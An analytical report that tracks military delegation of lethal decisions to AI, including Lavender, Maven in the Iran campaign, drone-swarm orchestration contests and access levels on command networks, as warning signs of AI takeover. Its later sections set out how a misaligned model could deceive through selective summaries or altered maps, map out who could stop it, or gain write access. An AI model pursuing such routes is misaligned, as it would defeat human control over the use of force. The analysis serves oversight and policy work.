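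The investigation rests on six unnamed sources, and the Guardian received their accounts before publication. According to the copy of the Guardian's report in the AI Incident Database, four of the six said that early in the war Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men it had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The figure does not show how many of these men the army attacked.

Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that it was right about a person's affiliation 90 percent of the time, Abraham reported. The army then authorised its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to examine why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on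 each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man, according to Abraham.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If the 10 percent error rate held across the list, 3,700 of those men had no such affiliation. Checking whether the target was male would have caught almost none of these errors. The 20-second figure comes from one person's account, and other officers may have taken longer.

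The IDF rejected this description in its reply to the Guardian, calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It wrote that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

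The two accounts differ partly because one describes what the directives required and the other describes what officers did. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could still have followed an instruction to examine every one. But the accounts also conflict over whether software identified the men, and an outsider can't settle that without the army's records.

If the sources are right, Lavender is a serious case of empty approval but fairly weak evidence of a path to takeover. By the counting rules above, approvals per engagement stayed at 1. The software sorted people into categories and could not plan. It also had no means of attack, so the bombing would have stopped if the officers had stopped approving targets. The lesson for more capable systems is how quickly the practice changed. One internal decision, based on one sample, removed most of the checking within weeks, and the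 public read about it more than five months later.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The US used AI on a larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials said that the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to support decisions, helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

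A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. A single team approving them all as they came up would have had little time to do more than agree, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before. So the pace doesn't show that approval was a formality. An observer would need to know how many people reviewed targets, and how long they spent on those that software had suggested during the fighting. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Cooper's predecessor, General Kurilla, described a system able to strike over a thousand targets "dynamically" every 24 hours. Militaries usually use that word for targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan, and those are the targets most likely to get a hurried review.

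Defenders of the system say people stayed in charge throughout. Global Security Review describes a process in which the software sorts and ranks information, analysts verify it, legal teams review it and commanders make the final decision. The British defence institute RUSI agrees that algorithms don't replace people entirely, but warns in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the technology may start to drive human decisions when people and machines work at such different speeds.

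On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. When CNN reported on the case, it was unclear whether AI had contributed to the error. The strike is therefore poor evidence about delegation either way. People working from old maps have bombed the wrong building many times, and even a careful reviewer can approve a mistake.

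The Iran case may have involved a general-purpose model capable of planning, which Lavender did not. Maven worked with Anthropic's Claude to generate target recommendations, according to Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog. If so, such a model was already helping to choose what to attack, and the approval of each target was the main check between its advice and the use of force. The law does little to protect that approval step. It holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI, according to the CNN report as carried by KTVZ.

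### How far people defer to machine advice

Experiments suggest that people readily defer to machines, even about killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played drone operators. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

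The images went by very fast, which left the volunteers unsure of their own memories and probably made them easier to sway. They were also not trained officers and did not risk court-martial for a mistake. These differences could make real operators more careful, though they could also be less careful when they are tired or the machine has been right all week.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on a new targeting tool may therefore leave military operators at the point where they trust it most. Directive 3000.09 requires training that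 covers a system's limitations, according to the Congressional Research Service, but whether this prevents overreliance depends on how thorough the training is.

Neither experiment measured how often officers overrule software in war, but both make the reports of rubber-stamping more plausible and give a reason to expect it elsewhere. A modern air campaign has all the conditions that Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) lists as encouraging rubber-stamping: short decision cycles, large numbers of targets and outputs that look authoritative.

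A military could test whether its human approvals are a real check on attacks. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes checking whether operators can explain why the software recommended a target, and whether they have enough time for a meaningful legal assessment. A more direct test would be to slip known false targets into the queue during an exercise. If reviewers approved 95 out of 100 of them, the review would clearly be failing, regardless of how long each decision took.

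Fixing the problem may be harder than detecting it. Wondrasek describes a proposal by Eli Talbert to hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement, and to have one person find targets and another authorise the attack. But the volunteers in the drone experiment also gave an answer before they heard from the robot, and most of them still abandoned it. Separating the two jobs looks more promising, provided the person who authorises the attack doesn't also see the software's recommendation.

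Nominal approval should count as a separate, weaker signal. It gives a misaligned system considerable influence over who gets attacked, but the system would lose that influence as soon as people became suspicious and stopped approving attacks, whereas under a standing permission they would have to intervene to stop it. Nominal approval also makes a formal change easier to justify, since a commander can point out that the reviewers agree with the software 99 percent of the time and only slow it down.

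### The V2U and two meanings of "fully autonomous"

Russia's V2U drone is the most commonly cited example of a weapon that already attacks without approval. CSIS calls it "fully autonomous" in a paper that also says no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy on a single platform. Later in the same paper, CSIS says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

The most likely explanation is that the paper uses two standards. Its denial that anyone has achieved full autonomy seems to refer to a machine that receives a goal and works out the rest, including its route, how to navigate without GPS, what to attack and how. A weapon can fall well short of that and still meet the Pentagon's definition, which requires only that it select and engage targets after activation. A V2U that flew to an area its crew had chosen and picked out a vehicle there would be autonomous under the Pentagon's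 directive but not fully autonomous by the stricter standard. CSIS does not offer this explanation. The stronger claim about Russia also appears in a passage urging the United States to start experimenting sooner, where a looser use of the term supports the argument.

The narrower standard is the relevant one for rules of engagement, because a drone that can't plan its own route may still kill somebody whom no officer has picked out. Published descriptions of the V2U cover its abilities but include little about its orders. Russian crews might launch it only at a column they have already seen, or they might send it to attack anything that looks military. The second order would be permission to attack a class of targets, but approvals per engagement would still be 1 because a person would launch each drone.

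In mid-2024, near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar, a small swarm reportedly cut its communications and attacked targets without human input. Wondrasek notes that the account remains unconfirmed and that Kyiv denies fielding such systems.

The V2U shows how much pressure there is to stop requiring approval of each attack when the enemy can jam the link used to give it. The drone is not a takeover risk by itself, because a single-use weapon that looks for vehicles has no way to coordinate a seizure of power.

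### Danger or military necessity

The argument that armies need to stop approving each attack starts with the link between a drone and its operator. Most drones need a constant connection, CSIS points out, and many become useless when jamming, distance or a hill cuts it. An army that approves every attack loses those drones. It also has to find a crew for each small drone while trying to fly thousands. CSIS argues that human operators will not be able to keep up with the amount of data, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" when a rival is learning from combat. An army that keeps people at the front may also have to rescue them. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

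Well before the Iran war, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, had said publicly that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. He added that someone would always be accountable but that people would contribute in a different way.

Critics reply that accountability means little if nobody looked at the target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns of a gradual drift in which militaries replace human judgement with probabilities, and protection for civilians declines without anyone deciding to lower it. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego published a letter that also objects on military grounds, warning that a hasty revision of Directive 3000.09 could lead to friendly fire and could cost the United States access to bases in countries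 whose civilians its weapons had harmed.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano (2026) reject the assumption that people stay in control by approving each strike. They argue that by the time an AI asks someone to approve or veto a strike, it is far too late in the process. The experiments on deference support them to some extent. If a reviewer with 20 seconds to decide agrees with nearly everything the AI recommends, a commander who spends a day deciding where drones may search for targets, what they may hit and when they must return could have more control. But this holds only if the limits are tight. A commander who sets loose limits and then stops supervising has given up the review of each strike without replacing it with another form of control.

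The necessity argument is much stronger for some delegations than for others. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack after it loses contact, and perhaps to let it search a small area for an hour, but it doesn't justify a permission that covers a whole province and never expires. An officer at headquarters can renew an order every evening even if the enemy is jamming drones at the front. A military can also get most of the speed it wants from permissions that cover a small area and expire soon. If it removes the time limit as well as the approval of each attack, wartime need explains less of its decision, and the signal deserves more weight.

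### The wording that would mark the change

Rules of engagement are usually secret, so outsiders mostly have to rely on doctrine, policy and official statements. Much of the wording in these documents could stay the same even if the rules stopped requiring approval of each attack. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight", which dates from November 2024. A commander could satisfy either standard without approving any individual target. US Army doctrine makes commanders the final approval authority for targeting, which seems stricter, but a commander could exercise that authority by approving a class of targets.

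A defence official gave Bloomberg a more specific assurance in June 2026. Amoussou reports that military leaders still make the decisions on the use of force and keep control of each engagement. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests otherwise. As Wondrasek quotes it from Bloomberg's report, it describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Such systems are compatible with per-engagement approval if AI initiates actions such as searches, but not if it initiates strikes.

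| Wording | Does it require a person to approve each attack? |
| --- | --- |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US policy) | No |
| "Appropriate human oversight" (UK policy) | No |
| Commanders are the final approval authority for targeting (US Army doctrine) | Not clearly, since they could approve a class of targets |
| Commanders keep control of each engagement (US official, June 2026) | Yes, if "control" means approval beforehand |
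| AI initiates actions with human monitoring (US joint doctrine, as reported) | No, if the actions include strikes |

The clearest sign would be a sentence permitting a system to engage a type of target "without further approval" in a given area, either until a set time or "until rescinded". Failing that, the best evidence would be a change in verbs, from requiring a person to approve or authorise each attack to asking a person to monitor, supervise or veto it. It also matters whether the person approves "targets" or "target types", because a single approval of a target type could permit several thousand attacks. Officials might also stop saying that commanders control each engagement. That would be weaker evidence than a change of text, since a new spokesperson may just prefer a different phrase, but it would be a good reason for a legislator to ask whether commanders still do.

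## Software agents that assign tasks to many weapons at once

A thousand drones would be far more useful for seizing power if one program could direct them all towards the same goal. If each searched for targets on its own, they would be of little use, however loose their orders. Orchestration software already does some of this coordination by combining sensor data and assigning tasks to many platforms. Armies want it because they have more drones than their staff can coordinate by hand.

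### From sensor data to orders

Suppose a brigade with 60 drones is looking for rocket launchers in a valley. Its software first merges the incoming reports. If a camera shows a vehicle in one place and a microphone picks up an engine 80 metres away, the software has to work out whether there is one vehicle or two. A mistake could send two drones after one launcher or leave a second launcher unnoticed.

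The software keeps a shared map of friendly and enemy positions, called a common picture. The map also shows who controls each drone and how much battery it has left, so a unit with no drones nearby can ask a neighbouring unit for help.

Next, the software matches targets to platforms. In an invented example, drone A has a 90 percent chance of destroying a launcher and an 80 percent chance of destroying a radar. Drone B's chances are 80 percent and 30 percent. A staff officer has decided that the launcher is worth 10 points and the radar 6. Sending the better drone to the more valuable target seems sensible, but it has the lower expected value:

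A to the launcher, B to the radar: 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.8

A to the radar, B to the launcher: 0.8 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 12.8

There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten drones with ten targets. No officer could compare them all, but a standard algorithm finds the best pairing almost instantly.

The software also plans routes so that drones don't collide with one another or fly into the path of friendly artillery. It sends each drone its task in a format the drone can use, then checks the results. If video shows the launcher driving away, the software puts it back on the target list.

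A general-purpose agent would add little to route planning, which is a geometry problem that fixed algorithms solve quickly and predictably. It would make the most difference to the matching step, because the algorithm can't start without the 10 and the 6. An agent told to stop the rocket fire by nightfall could choose those values itself, revise them at noon and add a bridge to the target list. The algorithm would still pair drones with targets, and its output would look no different, even though an agent had replaced the officer who used to choose the values. An agent could also replace the staff who turn a commander's wishes into orders and the analyst who judges whether a target needs a second strike.

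### What counts as the signal

The warning sign is an agent that turns a commander's goal into tasks for several platforms that take effect without a person reviewing each one. This includes tasks other than attacks, because a misaligned agent that only chose where drones flew could leave a headquarters undefended even if officers still approved every strike. The sign is much more serious if the agent also has standing permission to attack.

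Several common arrangements look similar from outside.

| Arrangement | Who works out the tasks | Does it count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operator flies 20 drones and gives each a route | The operator | No |
| A swarm keeps its spacing as it follows a leader | Nobody, since the drones only hold formation | No |
| An algorithm pairs drones with targets that an officer has listed and ranked | The algorithm, using the officer's priorities | No, unless an agent takes over the list |
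| A planning aid drafts 60 tasks, and an officer checks and sends each one | Software, subject to the officer's review | No |
| An agent receives a goal, then issues and changes tasks by itself | The agent | Yes |

The planning aid is the hardest of these to distinguish from the signal. An officer who approves all 60 tasks with one click after 20 seconds has spent a third of a second on each. If the launchers move once the mission begins and the agent issues another 240 tasks in response, the officer has reviewed at most 60 of 300, or 20 percent. The share of tasks that a person reviewed before they took effect is therefore a better measure than whether a contractor calls the product "decision support".

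An investigator could calculate that share from a system's logs. The records of target selection described in the Senate committee's draft defence bill might leave out tasks that only move drones. Liang reports that the bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The industry's vocabulary doesn't help much to identify the signal. Just Security discusses "agentic warfare", Scale AI's phrase for systems that would plan and execute actions in several steps. The company also uses the phrase for agents it describes as teammates, which propose courses of action to commanders. An agent that executes its own plan could be the signal, while one that only proposes plans is a planning aid.

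### Whether the software is itself a weapon

Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons, so whether an agent that directs a hundred drones counts as an autonomous weapon affects whether it needs that review. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in their July 2026 CSIS paper that it should count. They start from the directive's definition, which does not depend on what the system is made of. They argue that people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile that delivers the explosive, even though the choice of what to strike, and when, is moving to the software that directs these weapons.

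They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". They also cite the June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's update. The memorandum treats AI as a stack of layers and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems. If the definition covered only the munition, these safeguards would not apply to the layer that makes the lethal choice.

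Bondar and Mande want the United States to build this software quickly, and they see the wider definition as part of doing so properly. Their argument depends partly on a forecast that such software will "soon" select and engage targets without a human operator in the loop. They report that in Ukraine a commander still decides whether to attack.

Noah Tan's article in Just Security, also from July, argues for updating the directive without an overhaul. Tan would keep the existing categories and clarify how they apply to new uses of AI and to difficult cases, such as a swarm whose targets have scattered. On this view, a system's category still depends partly on what its operators authorise. One example is Anduril's Altius drones, which the company's Lattice software can coordinate as a hunting team under one person's command.

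Under a literal reading of Bondar and Mande's definition, Lattice could count as an autonomous weapon whatever its operators' orders, because the definition depends on what the software can do. An advantage is that the review would happen before someone changes a setting and gives the software more authority. But many command systems might soon qualify, which would give reviewers more work and make the label less useful for identifying which militaries had actually handed over a decision.

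The two positions are closer than their headlines suggest. Tan accepts that autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected platforms rather than in any one weapon, and that it is unclear where agentic warfare fits in the current policy. The remaining disagreement is over whether to rewrite the central definition or explain how it applies.

Bondar and Mande have the better argument for how to detect delegation that is relevant to an AI takeover. A reviewer could examine 60 drones one at a time, find nothing wrong with any of them and never consider the agent that directs them all. But their further proposal, that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, is too broad because it might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A narrower rule could cover software that sends tasks to armed platforms without a person reviewing each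 task.

### Delta, Svod and American spending

The best-known orchestration software in use is Ukraine's Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. According to CSIS, it grew one application at a time and now keeps drones out of one another's way, distinguishes friendly forces from enemy ones, streams live video with AI analysis and carries secure messages. Its developers connected it to older equipment, such as a Polish artillery system, only after it was working. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month, which would be unmanageable without such software.

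On this description, Delta gives people a shared picture and helps them coordinate, but they still choose the tasks, so it is not the warning sign. Delta has grown application by application, though, and a system that grows this way could one day gain a feature that assigns tasks by itself. This could happen without an announcement or a new purchase, so an outside observer who watched only for major contracts would miss it.

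Russian military theorists have repeatedly cited Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia has urgently begun building an equivalent, Svod. Russian drone units already use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools that originated with civilians and grew to meet demand at the front. CSIS presents these as practical tools for soldiers on the ground, and such tools fall far short of an agent that commands a force.

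American software is more fragmented. CSIS reports that every drone manufacturer supplies its own orchestration software, which works only with that company's drones. The Maven Smart System is used mainly for intelligence and targeting and was not built to direct thousands of drones in real time. Bondar and Mande consider this a serious weakness. They want the military to own a single software layer that every service uses and that works with any approved drone.

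Some of this fragmentation is protective, for the same reason that buying military AI from several providers helps. A single layer running one model everywhere would remove that protection. The military could get much of the benefit of integration by using common data formats while several independently built agents assign the tasks, though this would cost more and might be slower.

CSIS considers the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) best placed to build the single layer. The Pentagon set up DAWG in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for it for the 2027 fiscal year, 240 times as much. DAWG replaced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable drones, and CSIS describes it as moving fast to buy more. Even if Congress approves the request, the amount would indicate only how large a force an orchestration program might one day direct. It would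 not show which decisions the program would make, because an army that wanted vast numbers of drones under close human control would also ask for a great deal of money.

### What American trials ask of the operator

DAWG also sponsors the main American contest for orchestration software. On January 13, 2026, DAWG, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies, offered up to $100 million in prizes. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) treats the contest as a sign that the military is looking beyond buying drones in bulk to how to command them. That makes the contest more informative about delegation than DAWG's budget.

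The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, wanted people to command in plain language, stating desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. He also said that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. This requirement is demanding, but it does not amount to human approval, because an operator can understand exactly what a swarm is doing without having had any chance to review its tasks.

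Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes two sample commands from the contest's guidance, which give a better idea of how much the software might decide. The first is for five craft to form up diagonally, which leaves the software little to do but steer. The second is for vehicles to hold position, save battery and await orders unless a threat crosses a named line. It doesn't specify what counts as a threat or how to respond, so a person or the software would have to judge both.

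The software must also keep working when jamming or terrain cuts off the operator. Under the guidance, it should show accurately when this has happened, "preventing false assumptions of control". This safeguard is sensible, but it implies that tasks will sometimes continue, and perhaps change, while nobody can review them. NextGen Defense reports that swarms must stay within constraints the operator has clearly defined. How much protection this gives depends on the constraints. People would keep control of force under "stay inside this valley and do not fire", but not under "stay inside this province".

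None of these published requirements calls for a person to approve each task or rules it out, and a commander could require this when using the software. Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the contest would run in five phases, beginning with software alone. Later phases would develop "target-related awareness and sharing" and, finally, "launch to termination". The phase names suggest that the software would follow a drone through its whole mission, but they don't specify who would approve an attack.

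AI companies differed in how far they would participate in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. People familiar with the contest expected SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI to work on the entire project, Manson reported. Google won a place but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

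Anthropic submitted a losing bid in which Claude would translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, the bid did not use AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, and a human could monitor the system and stop it. A person familiar with the bid said Anthropic did not think it crossed the company's red line on fully autonomous weapons. The bid could still have met the definition of the signal here. Unless someone had to review Claude's tasks before they took effect, a frontier model would have been assigning tasks to many drones with only human supervision.

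Manson reported that some defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation, and that several people worried about what would happen if it turned speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop. The limit is reasonable for simple commands, such as an order to form up diagonally, which has essentially one correct translation. But an order to stop the rocket fire from a valley has hundreds of correct translations, and choosing among them means deciding which drones to send, what to look for and what to leave unguarded. If commanders speak more in terms of desired effects, as Donovan hopes they will, the AI will have to supply more of the plan.

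The contest has not yet settled how far that will go. On November 19, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, which would let a single operator direct a mixed fleet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps lead the Pentagon's drone effort, as saying that it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". That could mean that the operator approves every task, or only that no one else is involved. The department will publish the results when the contest ends.

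In a smaller experiment on January 8, 2026, the military's first "Swarm Forge" trial, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what needed to be hit. Taken literally, that would be a much larger delegation than the one described by Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the swarm. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details of the attack to the AI. The lead drone may simply have found the tanks that the operator had already chosen. When such a demonstration is used as evidence of delegation, who chose the targets matters more than how many drones took part.

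The product closest to the signal is Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator. The company describes a mission in which the software assigns tasks to a ground vehicle and several drones in ordinary language and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. When one drone identifies the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others, arranges the next actions itself and then assesses the damage. Scout AI describes the operator as "in the loop for supervision", though that role is usually called "on the loop". This is a company's account of its own product, so it is better evidence that someone has built such an agent than that any military force relies on one.

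### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command with what he called "service-like authorities". The American armed services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands use those forces in war. Hegseth wants the new command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A command with both kinds of power could buy an orchestration system, train people to use it and use it in combat.

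In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Liang reports that its responsibilities would include joint training, doctrine and operational employment. Doctrine is the most relevant of these, because whoever writes it can decide whether a person must review the tasks an agent assigns.

The command's approved mission is mostly about numbers of drones and their cost. In the planning memo of November 30 that Vincent obtained, Strasiser and Owen West, who leads the team setting up the command, wrote that the command would build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do, for instance by forcing it to use an expensive missile against a cheap drone. The mission also includes "persistent combat power", which may or may not involve autonomous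 attacks. The mission leaves out who approves an attack and which decisions software may make.

West and Strasiser wrote in the memo that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Here, "delegate" means giving legal powers to the command or its officials, not to an AI, so the phrase could mislead anyone searching official documents for signs of delegation to AI.

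The command is therefore weak evidence that the military is delegating authority to AI. A government that wanted huge numbers of cheap drones, each with a person approving its attacks, would also have good reason to create such a command. The command, DAWG's budget and the orchestration contest may well all follow from one decision to expand the drone force, so they should not count as three independent signals. DAWG co-sponsors the contest, and Strasiser is helping to set up the command while speaking for the orchestration programme.

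The command matters more for how widely a single agent could spread. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of one portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Each service will also set up a component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Central management with a branch in every service could make it much easier to use the same orchestration software across the services, although the command could also require several competing systems.

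Hegseth also announced new job categories and career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. This is mildly reassuring, because people who know how to coordinate drones could do it themselves if the military had to switch an agent off. If the command later cut those jobs while its fleet kept growing, the cuts would be stronger evidence of delegation than the command's creation.

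## AI systems with access to military command networks

Drones normally receive their orders over a command network. The warning sign is a general-purpose AI system gaining write access to such a network, which would let it change the shared picture of the battle or issue orders itself. A model with read-only access may be very useful to commanders, but it cannot direct drones.

### Five degrees of access

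A system with read access can view the common picture, the force's shared map, and answer questions about it. With drafting access, it can also write an order, but the order stays on an officer's screen until the officer sends or discards it. With queue access, the system can place an order on the network, where the order waits for a person to release it. With send access, the system can release the order itself, and a crew carries it out. At the highest level of access, a weapon accepts the order directly, with no person between the system's decision and the attack.

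An AI system has write access to a command network once it can add orders to a queue, because it is then changing something on the network. If queued orders go out after two minutes unless somebody objects, the system is in effect sending orders. A single setting may separate this kind of queue from one in which orders lapse unless somebody releases them.

An AI system that can edit the map also has write access, even if it can't issue orders. If it labels a column of ambulances as a rocket battery, officers who trust the map may order an attack, with every approval in place. Ordinary software already edits the map in narrow ways, such as merging two reports of one vehicle, but an agent that could change any entry would have far more influence.

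An AI model's permissions determine what it may do on a military network, while the network's classification determines who may see the information on it. A model on a top-secret network might only summarise reports, while one on an unclassified supply network might be able to redirect every fuel truck in a division. News coverage nevertheless tends to focus on when a model arrives on a classified network.

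Read access still carries risks. A misaligned model could leave a warning out of a summary, or learn which units could interfere with it later. It might also find a security flaw that gave it write access, although that would be a break-in, not delegation. But a model with only read access has to work through people, who can check its summaries against other sources and stop using it if they grow suspicious. If it can also issue orders through the network, those orders may take effect before anyone decides whether to trust it.

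An investigator could determine how much access a model has from permission records, which would show which account it uses and whether that account can release an order. The investigator would also need to check whether the receiving system requires a digital signature made with a key that only a person holds. A signature requirement is more robust than account permissions because it would still work if someone gave the model's account too many permissions.

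### One model in the Maven Smart System

These distinctions apply most obviously to the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds and which helped US forces choose targets in Iran.

In an invented case, a headquarters has reports of 300 suspected launch sites. A frontier model in Maven writes a paragraph on each site, giving its location, the last sighting and the buildings nearby. An officer reads the paragraphs, chooses 40 sites and sends drones to look at them. If the model leaves a school out of one paragraph, the result could be terrible, but an analyst can still check the original reports.

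The headquarters then loses half its staff to another front, and the commander lets the model send tasking orders, which tell a unit or a drone what to do. The model can now decide which roads the drones watch, even though the model, the screen and the classified network are the same as before.

| Access | What the model does | Who could still stop a bad order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Summarises 300 suspected sites | The officer who chooses among them |
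| Draft | Writes 40 orders on the officer's screen | The officer who decides whether to send them |
| Queue | Places 40 orders on the network | The officer who releases them, if unreleased orders lapse |
| Send | Sends 40 orders to drone crews | The crews, if an order strikes them as odd |
| Direct to weapon | Sends 40 orders to drones that obey automatically | A supervisor, if one notices in time |

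The crews are a weaker check than they seem because each sees only its own order, and an order to watch an empty road is not suspicious by itself. Only someone who saw all 40 orders together could notice that they left a gap.

### What the military has deployed

A senior Pentagon official told a conference in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

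In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered military leaders to make Maven a program of record by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. That status gives a system a settled place in the defence budget. It makes Maven harder to cancel but doesn't give any model permission to do anything.

Maven's spread is therefore not itself the warning sign, but it could make one more serious. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others that the military used to analyse data. If Maven's administrators gave a model send access, the change could reach many commands at once, and those commands would have fewer older systems to fall back on.

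Less is public about the models themselves. In May, eight companies agreed to deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name). Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

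Several of the eight companies with agreements mainly supply chips or cloud computing rather than frontier models, and Reflection had not publicly released any model by July. Officials did not say which models would run on the classified networks first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). SpaceX's Grok and Google's Gemini are available to all personnel on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, at Impact Level 5 and above, according to a Department of War project list. That doesn't establish which model, if any, now runs in Maven. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran there early in the Iran war, but Palantir has since removed it from Pentagon platforms, WinBuzzer reports.

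In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of tools that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. Scanning these systems requires read access, and presenting options involves at most drafting them.

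An agent could move a surveillance drone or edit the map without violating the part of that assurance about targets, but it would violate the broader part about every decision if officials meant that part literally. On a project page, the Department of War describes the purpose of Agent Network as battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The agents may only advise the people who carry out the later steps, but the phrase could also mean that they do more. If a future release kept the assurance about targets but dropped the one about decisions, that would be a good reason to ask what else the agents could now do.

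The Pentagon also may not know what all of its agents can do. Personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of them on GenAI.mil in its first five months. Most probably do office work, so the number is almost no evidence that the military has delegated the use of force. But Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official, who was not directly involved in Agent Network, conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Under those conditions, an agent could get write access because somebody copied the wrong permissions.

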